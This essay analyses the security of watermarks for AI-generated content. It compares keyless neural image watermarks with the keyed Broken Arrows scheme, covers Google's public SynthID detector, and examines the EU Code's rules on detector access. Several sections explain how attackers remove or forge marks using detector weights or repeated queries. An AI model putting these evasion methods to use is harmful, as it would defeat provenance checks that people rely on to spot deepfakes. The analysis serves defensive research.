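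A zero-knowledge proof hides the key but still reveals the detection result. Anyone who sees PVMark's green-token count can calculate the watermark score and the p-value, and Milis and colleagues found that p-values help attackers almost as much as token-level scores do. If a provider offered PVMark proofs for any submitted text, an attacker could learn from the counts without the key. Adelsbach and Sadeghi's protocol reveals only whether the score passes, but an attacker can still use that result to check whether a removal attempt has worked.

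Such proofs are therefore better suited to occasional disputes than to a public checking service. A provider with a split key could let everyone use the public half and prove the score from the private half only when somebody contests a result. A court could then verify an accusation of forgery without receiving the private key. Neither Milis and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues tested this combination.

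## Image watermarks that have no key

Split keys and zero-knowledge proofs assume that the watermark has a key. Many recent image watermarks have none. They consist of two trained neural networks, one that embeds a message and one that reads it, and anyone who obtains both can embed and read messages just as the provider can. Broken Arrows, an image watermark from 2008, has a secret key, and in 2026 researchers ran tests comparing it with two neural watermarks.

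### How a neural watermark is made

The provider adds this kind of mark to a finished image, whereas the pseudorandom codes of Gunn and colleagues mark an image as the model generates it. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) reports that industry has largely favoured marking finished images. Meta's Video Seal and Pixel Seal, Adobe's TrustMark and Google's SynthID for images all work this way. The basic design dates from HiDDeN, a 2018 system.

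The embedding network reduces the image to a smaller grid of features, mixes in the message, and expands the result into a faint pattern the size of the image. The system scales the pattern to a chosen strength and adds it to the pixels. The reading network turns an image into a list of numbers, and its final layer converts the list into one number per message bit, positive for 1 and negative for 0. Video Seal carries 256 bits and TrustMark carries 100.

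Developers train the two networks together. They mark an image, damage it with an edit such as compression or cropping, and run the reading network on the result to see how much of the message it recovers. They then adjust both networks to reduce the number of wrong bits and the visible change to the image. After many rounds, the networks converge on a pattern that survives the edits used in training.

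Designers of earlier watermarks could make a mark survive rotation and resizing, but the mark then became vulnerable to cropping. Developers of neural watermarks largely solved this problem by including all three edits in the training, though results vary. In Gesny and Giboulot's tests, a 90-degree rotation reduced Video Seal's reliable capacity from 225 bits to 210, and TrustMark's from 61 bits to less than one.

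### What takes the place of the key

The message is not a key, because anyone with the reading network can extract it from a marked image, and anyone with the embedding network can put it into another image. The only secret is the networks' weights, the millions of numbers set during training, so a provider that publishes them has no secret left.

Fernandez's suggestion that the weights are the key is reasonable in that an attacker without them is at a disadvantage. But weights are a poor substitute for a key, because a provider can change them only by training new networks. A cipher key is also drawn at random, so its designer can calculate how many guesses an attacker would need, which nobody can do for weights produced by a published training method. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026) argues that treating the model as the key is not enough for networks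 that hide one image inside another, because their layers use well-known mathematical operations that an attacker could analyse and perhaps reverse.

If a provider keeps the reading network on its own servers instead of using a key, nobody has to distribute, store or replace keys. *Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, describes this practical appeal but rejects the approach as security by obscurity. If the weights leak, an attacker can target the detector directly, and even without a leak, repeated queries may reveal enough to approximate it.

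Hiding only part of the system does not help much. Gesny and Giboulot consider a provider that publishes everything except the reading network's final layer. They show that an attacker could work out that layer from images the attacker had watermarked. If the layer takes n numbers as input, n + 1 images are enough.

Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Watermarking*, found that an attacker needs only one marked image to remove the watermark that Meta's keyless Watermark Anything adds, or to copy it to other images.

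### The cones of Broken Arrows

*Broken Arrows* (Furon and Bas, 2008) describes a watermark that carries no message and can only be detected as present or absent. The detector first applies a public wavelet transform, which separates the coarse shapes in an image from finer and finer detail. It then uses the secret key to combine the resulting numbers into a much shorter list. In the version that Gesny and Giboulot tested, this step reduces 60,492 numbers to 128.

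These 128 numbers are the coordinates of the image's point in a 128-dimensional space. The key also defines a set of secret directions in this space. Around each direction is a double cone, shaped like an hourglass centered on the origin. The detector reports a watermark if the image's point lies inside any of the cones. Only the point's direction from the origin matters, not its distance. Raising an image's contrast moves its point outward along roughly the same line, so the point tends to stay in the cone.

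The embedder marks an image by moving the image's point into the nearest cone, as far from the border as the permitted change allows.

The cones are wide, but in a space with many dimensions they contain hardly any of the possible directions. If a double cone makes an angle θ with its axis in a space of M dimensions, the share of directions inside it is

1 − I(cos² θ; ½, (M − 1)/2),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics. For an angle of 62 degrees the formula gives these values:

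| Dimensions | Share of all directions inside the double cone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 128 | About 2 in 100 million |

If the points of unmarked images are equally likely to lie in any direction, this share is the false positive rate for one cone. Gesny and Giboulot used 50 cones, so the total rate at this angle is at most about one in a million. Someone without the key does not know where the cones are.

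### What the BOWS-2 contest disclosed

Furon and Bas designed Broken Arrows for BOWS-2, the second "Break Our Watermarking System" contest. According to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Break Our Watermarking System 2nd Ed*, the contest ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008 as part of ECRYPT, a European research network.

*Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes a contest in which the organisers gave contestants more help in each of three episodes. In the first, contestants had three marked images and could query an online detector 30 times a day. In the second, the organisers lifted the daily limit. In the third, they released the watermark's design and 10,000 images that all carried the same mark. Only the key remained secret, so this episode tested Kerckhoffs's principle directly.

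Even at its effective length of 128 bits, the key had far too many possible values to search. Bas and Furon calculated that the secret directions alone would have given an effective length of more than 1,050 bits, but the contest software generated them from a 128-bit number.

Contestants could instead learn about the key from the marked images. Xie, Furon and Fontaine (2010) reported that Broken Arrows was very robust in the first episode, but that later episodes revealed security flaws once contestants could study many images marked with the same key. They proposed a different embedding technique and a fainter mark, which they found were enough to counter the attacks. Bas and Furon also simulated a simpler version with one secret direction and found that a small number of marked images drastically reduced the effective key length.

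Broken Arrows therefore did not fully satisfy the principle in its original form. The contest does not show how much of the damage came from publishing the design, because the organisers released the design and the large collection of images together.

### The 2026 comparison

Gesny and Giboulot compared Broken Arrows with Video Seal and TrustMark on 200 photographs. They converted the two neural watermarks into detectors that only report whether a mark is present, and set all three to a false positive rate of one in a million. They also scaled the marks so that each changed the image by the same amount, 42 decibels.

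Decibels here measure how close two images are, so a higher figure means a smaller change. If e is the typical (root-mean-square) change in a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the measure is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e).

A drop of 20 decibels means that the change is ten times as large.

| PSNR | Typical change in each colour value |
|---|---|
| 60 dB | 0.26 |
| 42 dB | 2.0 |
| 40 dB | 2.6 |
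| 30 dB | 8.1 |

Attackers who had the complete neural detector, including its weights, could remove the Video Seal and TrustMark watermarks while keeping the image at close to 60 decibels. At that level, a colour value typically changes by 0.26 of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. This is equivalent to changing about one colour value in fifteen by a single step, which no viewer would notice.

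For Broken Arrows, the researchers also disclosed the key and calculated the best possible attack. It succeeded on every image only at around 40 decibels, which meant changing the image about ten times as much as with the neural watermarks and slightly more than the embedder had.

The difference arises because the wavelet transform preserves distances, so a small change to the pixels can move the image's point only a small distance. Even an attacker who knows exactly where the cone is must still move the point to the cone's border. A neural network has no such limit. Training on a finite set of images leaves it with blind spots, where a tiny change to the pixels changes the output a great deal, and an attacker with the weights can find them easily.

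In their later paper, Gesny and Giboulot estimated how much each system can magnify a small change. The figure was 1 for Broken Arrows, 120 for TrustMark, 595 for Video Seal and 1,079 for Pixel Seal. These figures are only a rough guide and are weaker evidence than the removal tests, because doubling all of a network's outputs would double its figure without changing any of its decisions.

The comparison also included attackers with less access:

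| Access | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The whole detector, including the key to Broken Arrows | The neural marks failed near 60 dB and Broken Arrows near 40 dB |
| Query-only | Yes/no answers to 2,000 queries | The neural marks failed at nearly 15 dB higher than Broken Arrows, or with changes between five and six times smaller |
| Indirect | No detector, but a substitute source of feedback | Broken Arrows was the most secure at 35 dB and above, and Video Seal at lower quality |
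| None | The marked image only | All three marks survived until the image fell to 30 dB or below |

The bottom row shows roughly how much disclosure helps an attacker. Without access to the detector, all three watermarks were similarly hard to remove, and an attacker had to change colour values by about 8 steps or more. Full access reduced this to about 0.26 steps for the neural watermarks, Video Seal and TrustMark, a factor of about 30, and to 2.6 steps for Broken Arrows, a factor of about 3. By this measure, the neural watermarks depend on secrecy, while Broken Arrows mostly does not.

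### Where the older scheme does worse

Broken Arrows did worse than the neural watermarks against attacks that re-create an image from a compressed description, because these attacks discard some of the finer detail, where Broken Arrows puts much of its signal. This explains why Video Seal did better in the indirect test once the attacker could accept lower image quality. When the attacker had no access, Video Seal was also slightly more robust than Broken Arrows, while TrustMark failed under strong JPEG compression.

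The comparison leaves out cropping and rotation. According to *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media* (2020), Broken Arrows is not robust to either. Gesny and Giboulot argue that a provider can handle such edits separately, by dividing the image into patches or realigning it before detection. They may be right, but they did not test this, and people often crop images. Broken Arrows also can't carry a message, such as a user's identity, which is what developers mainly built the neural systems to do.

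Gesny and Giboulot used a new key for every image, so their attackers could not exploit the leak that contestants found in BOWS-2. A provider could not easily do the same, because its detector would have to test every image against all the keys, and each extra key adds false positives.

They also tested only removal. Broken Arrows is a secret-key watermark, so anyone who has its complete detector can forge the mark by pushing an unmarked photograph into one of the cones, even though the mark remains fairly hard to remove.

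### Would a key repair a neural watermark?

In their September 2026 paper, Gesny and Giboulot added a key to a neural watermark and called the result Secure Neural Watermarking (SNW). They trained two networks to embed and recover any direction in a 768-dimensional space. The key is a secret rotation of this space. The provider rotates the message before embedding it and reverses the rotation after reading it. Anyone who uses the wrong key should get random bits. The provider can publish both networks and change the key without retraining them.

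The researchers call such a system secure for a given number of images if a forger who has seen that many marked images can do no better than guess. They proved security against attackers who use principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. If the message fills all 768 dimensions, the outputs for marked images vary equally in every direction, just as they do for unmarked ones. The attacker then learns nothing about the key from this analysis, however many images they collect. A shorter message needs random noise in the remaining dimensions to get the same protection, and the noise weakens the mark.

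The key did not reduce how much data an image could hold. With nearly the same network design as Pixel Seal and an equally strong mark, SNW could carry about 685 bits in an unedited image, compared with Pixel Seal's 240. The proof does not cover other kinds of statistical analysis, such as the signal-separation techniques that Cayre and Bas used to estimate spread-spectrum carriers in 2008.

More seriously, the key does not make the network less sensitive to small changes. An attacker who has the public reading network does not need the secret rotation to look for a slight change that disturbs the network's output on a marked image, or one that gives another image the same output as a genuine marked image. Gesny and Giboulot acknowledge this but leave it, as a separate problem, to research on the security of neural networks. They did not estimate SNW's sensitivity, but SNW uses the architecture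 of Pixel Seal, the most sensitive system they measured.

They justify the separation by pointing out that such an attack alters one image at a time, whereas a stolen key lets a forger put any message into any image. The difference matters to a provider, which can recover more easily from a few forgeries than from losing its key, but it matters less to a photographer, because one forged mark is enough to discredit a genuine picture.

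Other researchers had already combined a secret direction with a neural network. One method in Fernandez's thesis uses the same cone-shaped region as Broken Arrows but places it in the network's output space. Tarhini and colleagues warn that attackers can still remove or copy such marks because that space has relatively few dimensions.

A key is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop a simple kind of forgery, in which an attacker copies the faint watermark pattern from one image to another. In the first version of SNW, which has a key, the copied pattern conveyed about 86 bits, compared with less than one for the keyless Pixel Seal. Gesny and Giboulot reduced this to 0.2 bits with extra training that made the pattern depend on its original image. *ResGuard* (2026) proposes a similar repair for existing neural watermarks that does not require a key.

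Where the key acts also matters. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026), an earlier paper by Gesny and Giboulot, argues that a watermark must hide both the message and the signal that carries it. By that standard, it rates Gaussian Shading and the image watermarks based on pseudorandom codes poorly. Both have keys, but an attacker who knows the system can take the signal from a single marked image and reuse it in a new one.

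Adding a key would therefore fix one fault of neural watermarks, because the provider could publish its method and still have a secret it can replace. The provider still could not safely publish a working detector, because the detector reads the mark with the same secret rotation used to write it.

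## Google's open SynthID image detector and the EU rules on detector access

Since October 2026, anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account can check whether a picture carries SynthID, the neural watermark that Google adds to its AI-generated images. Google runs the detector on its own servers and returns only the result. An EU code of practice, which Google has signed, requires providers to let the public check for their marks but does not require them to publish their detectors.

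### What Google has published about SynthID for images

In their 2025 paper, Gowal and colleagues described how they trained SynthID's embedding and detecting networks, which edits and attacks they considered, and why they chose the design. The main text does not give the networks' architecture, and Google keeps the weights private. They reported test results for SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, rather than for the version that marks Google's own images.

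SynthID-O can hide a 136-bit message in a picture, and the message can distinguish between companies that use the same watermark. The detecting network has one output for whether a mark is present and separate outputs for the bits of the message. The paper mentions secret keys mainly in connection with encoding the message, so detecting a mark seems to depend only on the network's weights, as in the keyless watermarks that Gesny and Giboulot tested.

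Google reported detection rates above 99% at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the rate Gesny and Giboulot used. After the harshest edits, the best competitor, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 83% of marked images.

To decide whether a score is high enough, Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing it with the scores of n images known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

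If four of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new one, p is 5 / 10,000, or 0.0005. With n unmarked images, the smallest possible p is 1 / (n + 1), so a provider that wants a false positive rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 of them. The hidden bits usually do not behave like coin tosses, and this method does not assume that they do. But its limit on false positives holds only for images like those in the comparison set.

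### The threat model

Gowal and colleagues consider attackers who want to remove the watermark, forge it, change its message, extract a secret key or copy the networks. Some attackers can only submit images to the detector, while others have the complete networks. An attacker may also have the same picture with and without its mark.

The researchers tried to defend against stronger attacks than they expected in practice, but their main aim was to make query-based attacks impractical at scale, which they call "a more achievable goal than defending against a determined white-box adversary". They also write that watermarks are particularly easy to remove once a network is public, and that security for public models needs more work. Google therefore does not claim that SynthID would remain secure if its detector were published.

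If the weights count as the key, Kerckhoffs's principle allows them to stay secret. It still requires the watermark to stay secure against attackers who know everything else, and outsiders cannot fully test that without knowing the architecture.

To defend against forgery, Google trained the mark to depend on the picture, so that a mark copied from one picture should not work in another. The paper also suggests storing a fingerprint of each generated picture, a short description that still matches after small changes to the picture. The detector would accept a mark only if the picture also matched a stored fingerprint.

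A fingerprint database could stop some forgeries even after the detector leaked, because it would not contain the forged picture's fingerprint. But accidental matches become more common as the database grows, so Google would have to delete old fingerprints. Genuine pictures whose fingerprints had been deleted would then fail the test. Outsiders would also have to rely on Google to search the database.

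### From selected testers to everyone

Google announced the detector in May 2025 for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, that version also accepted text, and it indicated which parts of an image were most likely to carry a mark. Google later let all Gemini app users check images. By then it had marked over 20 billion items, according to its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

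Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* on 7 October 2026 that the detector was open to everyone as a standalone website. According to company figures in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, along with 240,000 years of audio. Google also says its checks in Search, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser handle over a million requests a day.

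The website also recognises marks in media from OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google says that Apple will follow soon. A shared watermark lets a journalist check for several companies' marks at once, but one successful attack could affect all of them. CSS had this problem, because attackers who broke it through one company's software player exposed every studio's films.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector website accepts images, video and audio, but not text files. For an image, the site reports only whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry one. Google advises users to gather other evidence because heavy editing can destroy the watermark and, in very rare cases, the detector flags a file that never had one. The website's documents do not give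 a false positive rate.

A positive result also does not show whether AI made a picture or only edited it. A real photograph retouched with Google's tools tests positive even though the event it shows took place. A better key would not solve this, because the mark is genuine.

### The reverse-engineering claim

In April 2026, a software developer with the username Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID for images without any inside access. The developer published code and said it could remove the watermark from generated images or add it to others. Google denied this. *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (Weatherbed, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "It is incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks."

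Aloshdenny and Google disagree less about removal than they appear to. Aloshdenny admitted to only confusing the detector, not deleting the mark from the picture, but that still counts as removal if the detector no longer recognises the picture. Google denied that the tool works systematically, but not that it sometimes works. Weatherbed had not tried the tool and could not vouch for it.

It is still unclear how often the tool defeats the detector and how much it damages the picture. The claim about forgery matters more, because University of Waterloo researchers had already reported that their own tool removed most SynthID marks. The quoted denial does not mention forgery. If the developer could put a working mark into an unrelated picture, Google's training did not fully succeed in tying each mark to its picture. An independent test on new images could settle both questions, if Google has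 not changed its networks in the meantime.

The claim came six months before Google opened the website, so the website cannot have caused it. But Gemini app users could already check images, and anyone developing a removal tool could have used those checks to test it.

Google has not published SynthID's architecture, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developer found something harmful or only learned details that could be made public without weakening a secure system.

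### What open queries add, and what limits can prevent

An attacker can use the detector to check whether a removal attempt has worked, or to learn how the detector responds to many slightly different pictures. The first use takes very few queries and the second usually takes many, so a rate limit is much better at preventing the second.

The Gemini app allows each user about 10 image checks a day, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Gesny and Giboulot gave their query-only attackers 2,000 queries, which at that rate would take 200 days with one account, or one day with 200 accounts. The limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain in large numbers, so requiring users to sign in has some security value. If Google counts checks separately in the app, in Search and on the website, an attacker can also get more checks a day by using all three.

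Someone who wants to release a single altered picture is well within the limit. By the Waterloo researchers' figures, an attacker using their tool without a detector would have about a one-in-five chance of releasing a picture that still tested positive. With one query, the attacker could check the picture before releasing it.

Limits on the number of checks are more effective against a forger who submits unmarked pictures until one passes by accident. At 10 checks a day, this takes 100 days on average if the false positive rate is one in a thousand, and about 270 years if it is one in a million. A forger who can build a picture to trigger the detector does not have to wait for a false positive.

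A detector that answers only yes or no is harder to attack because each answer gives the attacker at most one bit of information. A numerical score would show whether each small change had weakened the mark, even when the yes-or-no answer stayed the same. In Meta's tests on text watermarks, yes-or-no answers helped forgers far less than token-level scores did. Google's early detector also revealed more than the public one, because it showed where in an image the mark was likely to be.

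The website's terms ban automated bulk checking, and Rijo reports that the site keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. The fingerprints could help Google notice when somebody repeatedly submits altered copies of the same picture. An attacker will ignore the ban, so it only helps if Google can detect violations.

Google has also restricted other companies' software from accessing the detector. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reported that the detector had no public programming interface, partly because Google did not want to help people bypass detection. Google planned a controlled interface for trusted partners, and Indicator later reported that Google had launched a detection service on Google Cloud.

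### What the EU Code requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, sets out how providers can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Google signed it in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

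Images, audio and video generally need both signed metadata, which anyone can check, and an invisible watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which providers must add if the text is longer than 200 tokens.

Under sub-measure 2.1.1, a provider can make its detector available in three ways:

- a public specification from which anyone can build a detector;
- software that users run themselves;
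- a cloud service that answers queries.

Access must be free, although providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations must always have free access, with no limit on the number of requests.

Sub-measure 2.1.2 of the Code requires a detector to be open to the general public if the public may see the content. As an exception, providers may restrict detectors for watermarks in free-form text to verified experts. According to the Code, this is because such watermarks are less reliable and the results could be misleading. Providers must lift the restriction when more reliable methods become the state of the art. Anthropic's restricted detector for Claude's text fits this exception.

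Under sub-measure 2.1.3(h), providers must follow cybersecurity best practices to protect access to a detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the security of the marking method. Measure 3.3 also encourages rate limits.

Users must be able to download a digitally signed copy of a result, with a timestamp and a hash of the file they submitted. Such a copy could show a court what the provider's detector reported on a given day, but not that the detector was right.

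### How far the Code favours public designs

The Code permits both secret and public detectors, but several of its rules are easier to follow with a publicly detectable watermark.

| Part of the Code | Provider with a secret detector | Provider with a publicly detectable watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Form of access (2.1.1) | Has to run a cloud service | Can publish a specification or software |
| Protection of access (2.1.3(h)) | Has to guard the detector | Has no secret in the detector to guard |
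| Old marks (2.1.4) | Has to keep old keys or networks both working and secret | Has to keep old public keys available |
| Rate limits (3.3) | Can use them to slow attacks | Cannot impose them on detectors that users run themselves |
| Interoperability (3.4) | Has to connect its service to others or share a detector | Can let anyone build a detector for many providers' marks |

Not every provider can use all three forms of access equally well. A specification or downloadable software would reveal the key of a secret-key watermark, or the weights of a keyless one. Under Sub-measure 2.1.3(h), providers that want to keep these secret therefore have little choice but to offer a cloud service. Since they generally have to offer it free of charge, a public design could also save them money.

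The Code comes closest to requiring Kerckhoffs's principle in its rules on security testing. Providers must assess how well their marks resist removal, copying and other malicious changes, including whether the detector can detect tampering. However, each provider decides which threats are plausible and need not assume that attackers know its method. It may use its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and may decide whether to involve independent experts. A provider could therefore pass its own tests only because its testers did not know how the mark works.

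The rule on old marks makes a leaked key harder to deal with. Under sub-measure 2.1.4, a provider may retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises earlier marks, even if the key has leaked. The provider could still use a new key for new output and report matches to the old key separately, with a warning that others can forge the old mark. This warning should be compatible with the Code, which allows additional information in results.

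If a company closes without a replacement, it must hand its detector to the authorities in confidence. Regulators could then still identify the company's old content, but the public no longer could. If the company had published its detector, anyone with a copy could keep using it.

Providers must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way to query each other's detectors, build a shared detector that other signatories can join, or add a publicly readable signpost to the content showing which detector to use. They may also choose another solution that works comparably well. Google's website already resembles a shared detector, but to qualify as one it would have to be open to any signatory, including small companies.

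A signpost can be public even if the main watermark is not. Forging a signpost only sends the user to a detector that should find no mark, and removing one makes the right detector harder to find but leaves the main watermark in place. None of the interoperability options requires a provider to publish its main detector.

Rate limits conflict with the promise of unlimited requests for researchers, journalists and the other named groups. The daily limits on Google's website are too low for a newsroom or laboratory that needs to check thousands of files, so Google would have to give these groups another way to access the detector, such as its cloud service. An attacker who took over one of their accounts could then make far more queries than an ordinary user. Providers can reduce this risk by verifying users and watching for unusual patterns, but this becomes harder as the groups get broader.

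The Code also requires detectors to report any additional information they find in the watermark, and allows them to show which parts of a file AI changed. But it encourages providers to reserve detailed results for some users, because too much detail may confuse the public. Restricting access also keeps information from attackers.

### Restricted access or openness

The main argument for keeping SynthID's detector private is that Video Seal and TrustMark, which use the same general design, failed easily once attackers had their weights. Nobody has published such a test of SynthID. If Google published the detector's weights, it could not take them back, and items already in circulation would keep their old watermarks.

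Publication would also make Google's query limits useless against forgers. The Code's exception for text adds a different argument for restricting access, which is that the public may trust weak results too much. This argument applies less to images, which have room for a stronger mark.

The public has already benefited from being able to check images. In July 2026, a fabricated picture of US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms, and its SynthID mark showed that it was AI-generated. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the mark had survived screenshots.

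Outside users also find faults. In the same month, the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories (2026) noticed that Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same video. When a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the result for the first file each time. After Lead Stories reported the problem, Google told the organisation on 16 July that it was fixed. According to Constantin, Reuters found that month that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own generated images after they were cropped.

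All of these cases required only query access, so they support letting the public use a detector but not publishing its code and weights. On current evidence, a public query service with tight limits is the better choice for a keyless watermark such as SynthID. Researchers with high-volume access could measure the website's false positive rate, which Google has not disclosed, without receiving the weights.

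Some benefits require a published detector. A journalist who wants to check a confidential photograph has to sign in and upload it to Google. Simons (2026) confirmed the sign-in requirement with the company in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. The Code requires providers to delete submitted files immediately, but the journalist has to trust that they do. Someone who ran the detector on their own computer would not have to trust the provider with the file or depend on the provider's service staying available.

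The Code encourages research on detectors that people can run locally. Gowal and colleagues name public detection with digital signatures as a goal for future work, and they expect it to require longer hidden messages. Even a compact BLS signature needs 384 bits, nearly three times as many as SynthID-O can hide in a picture.
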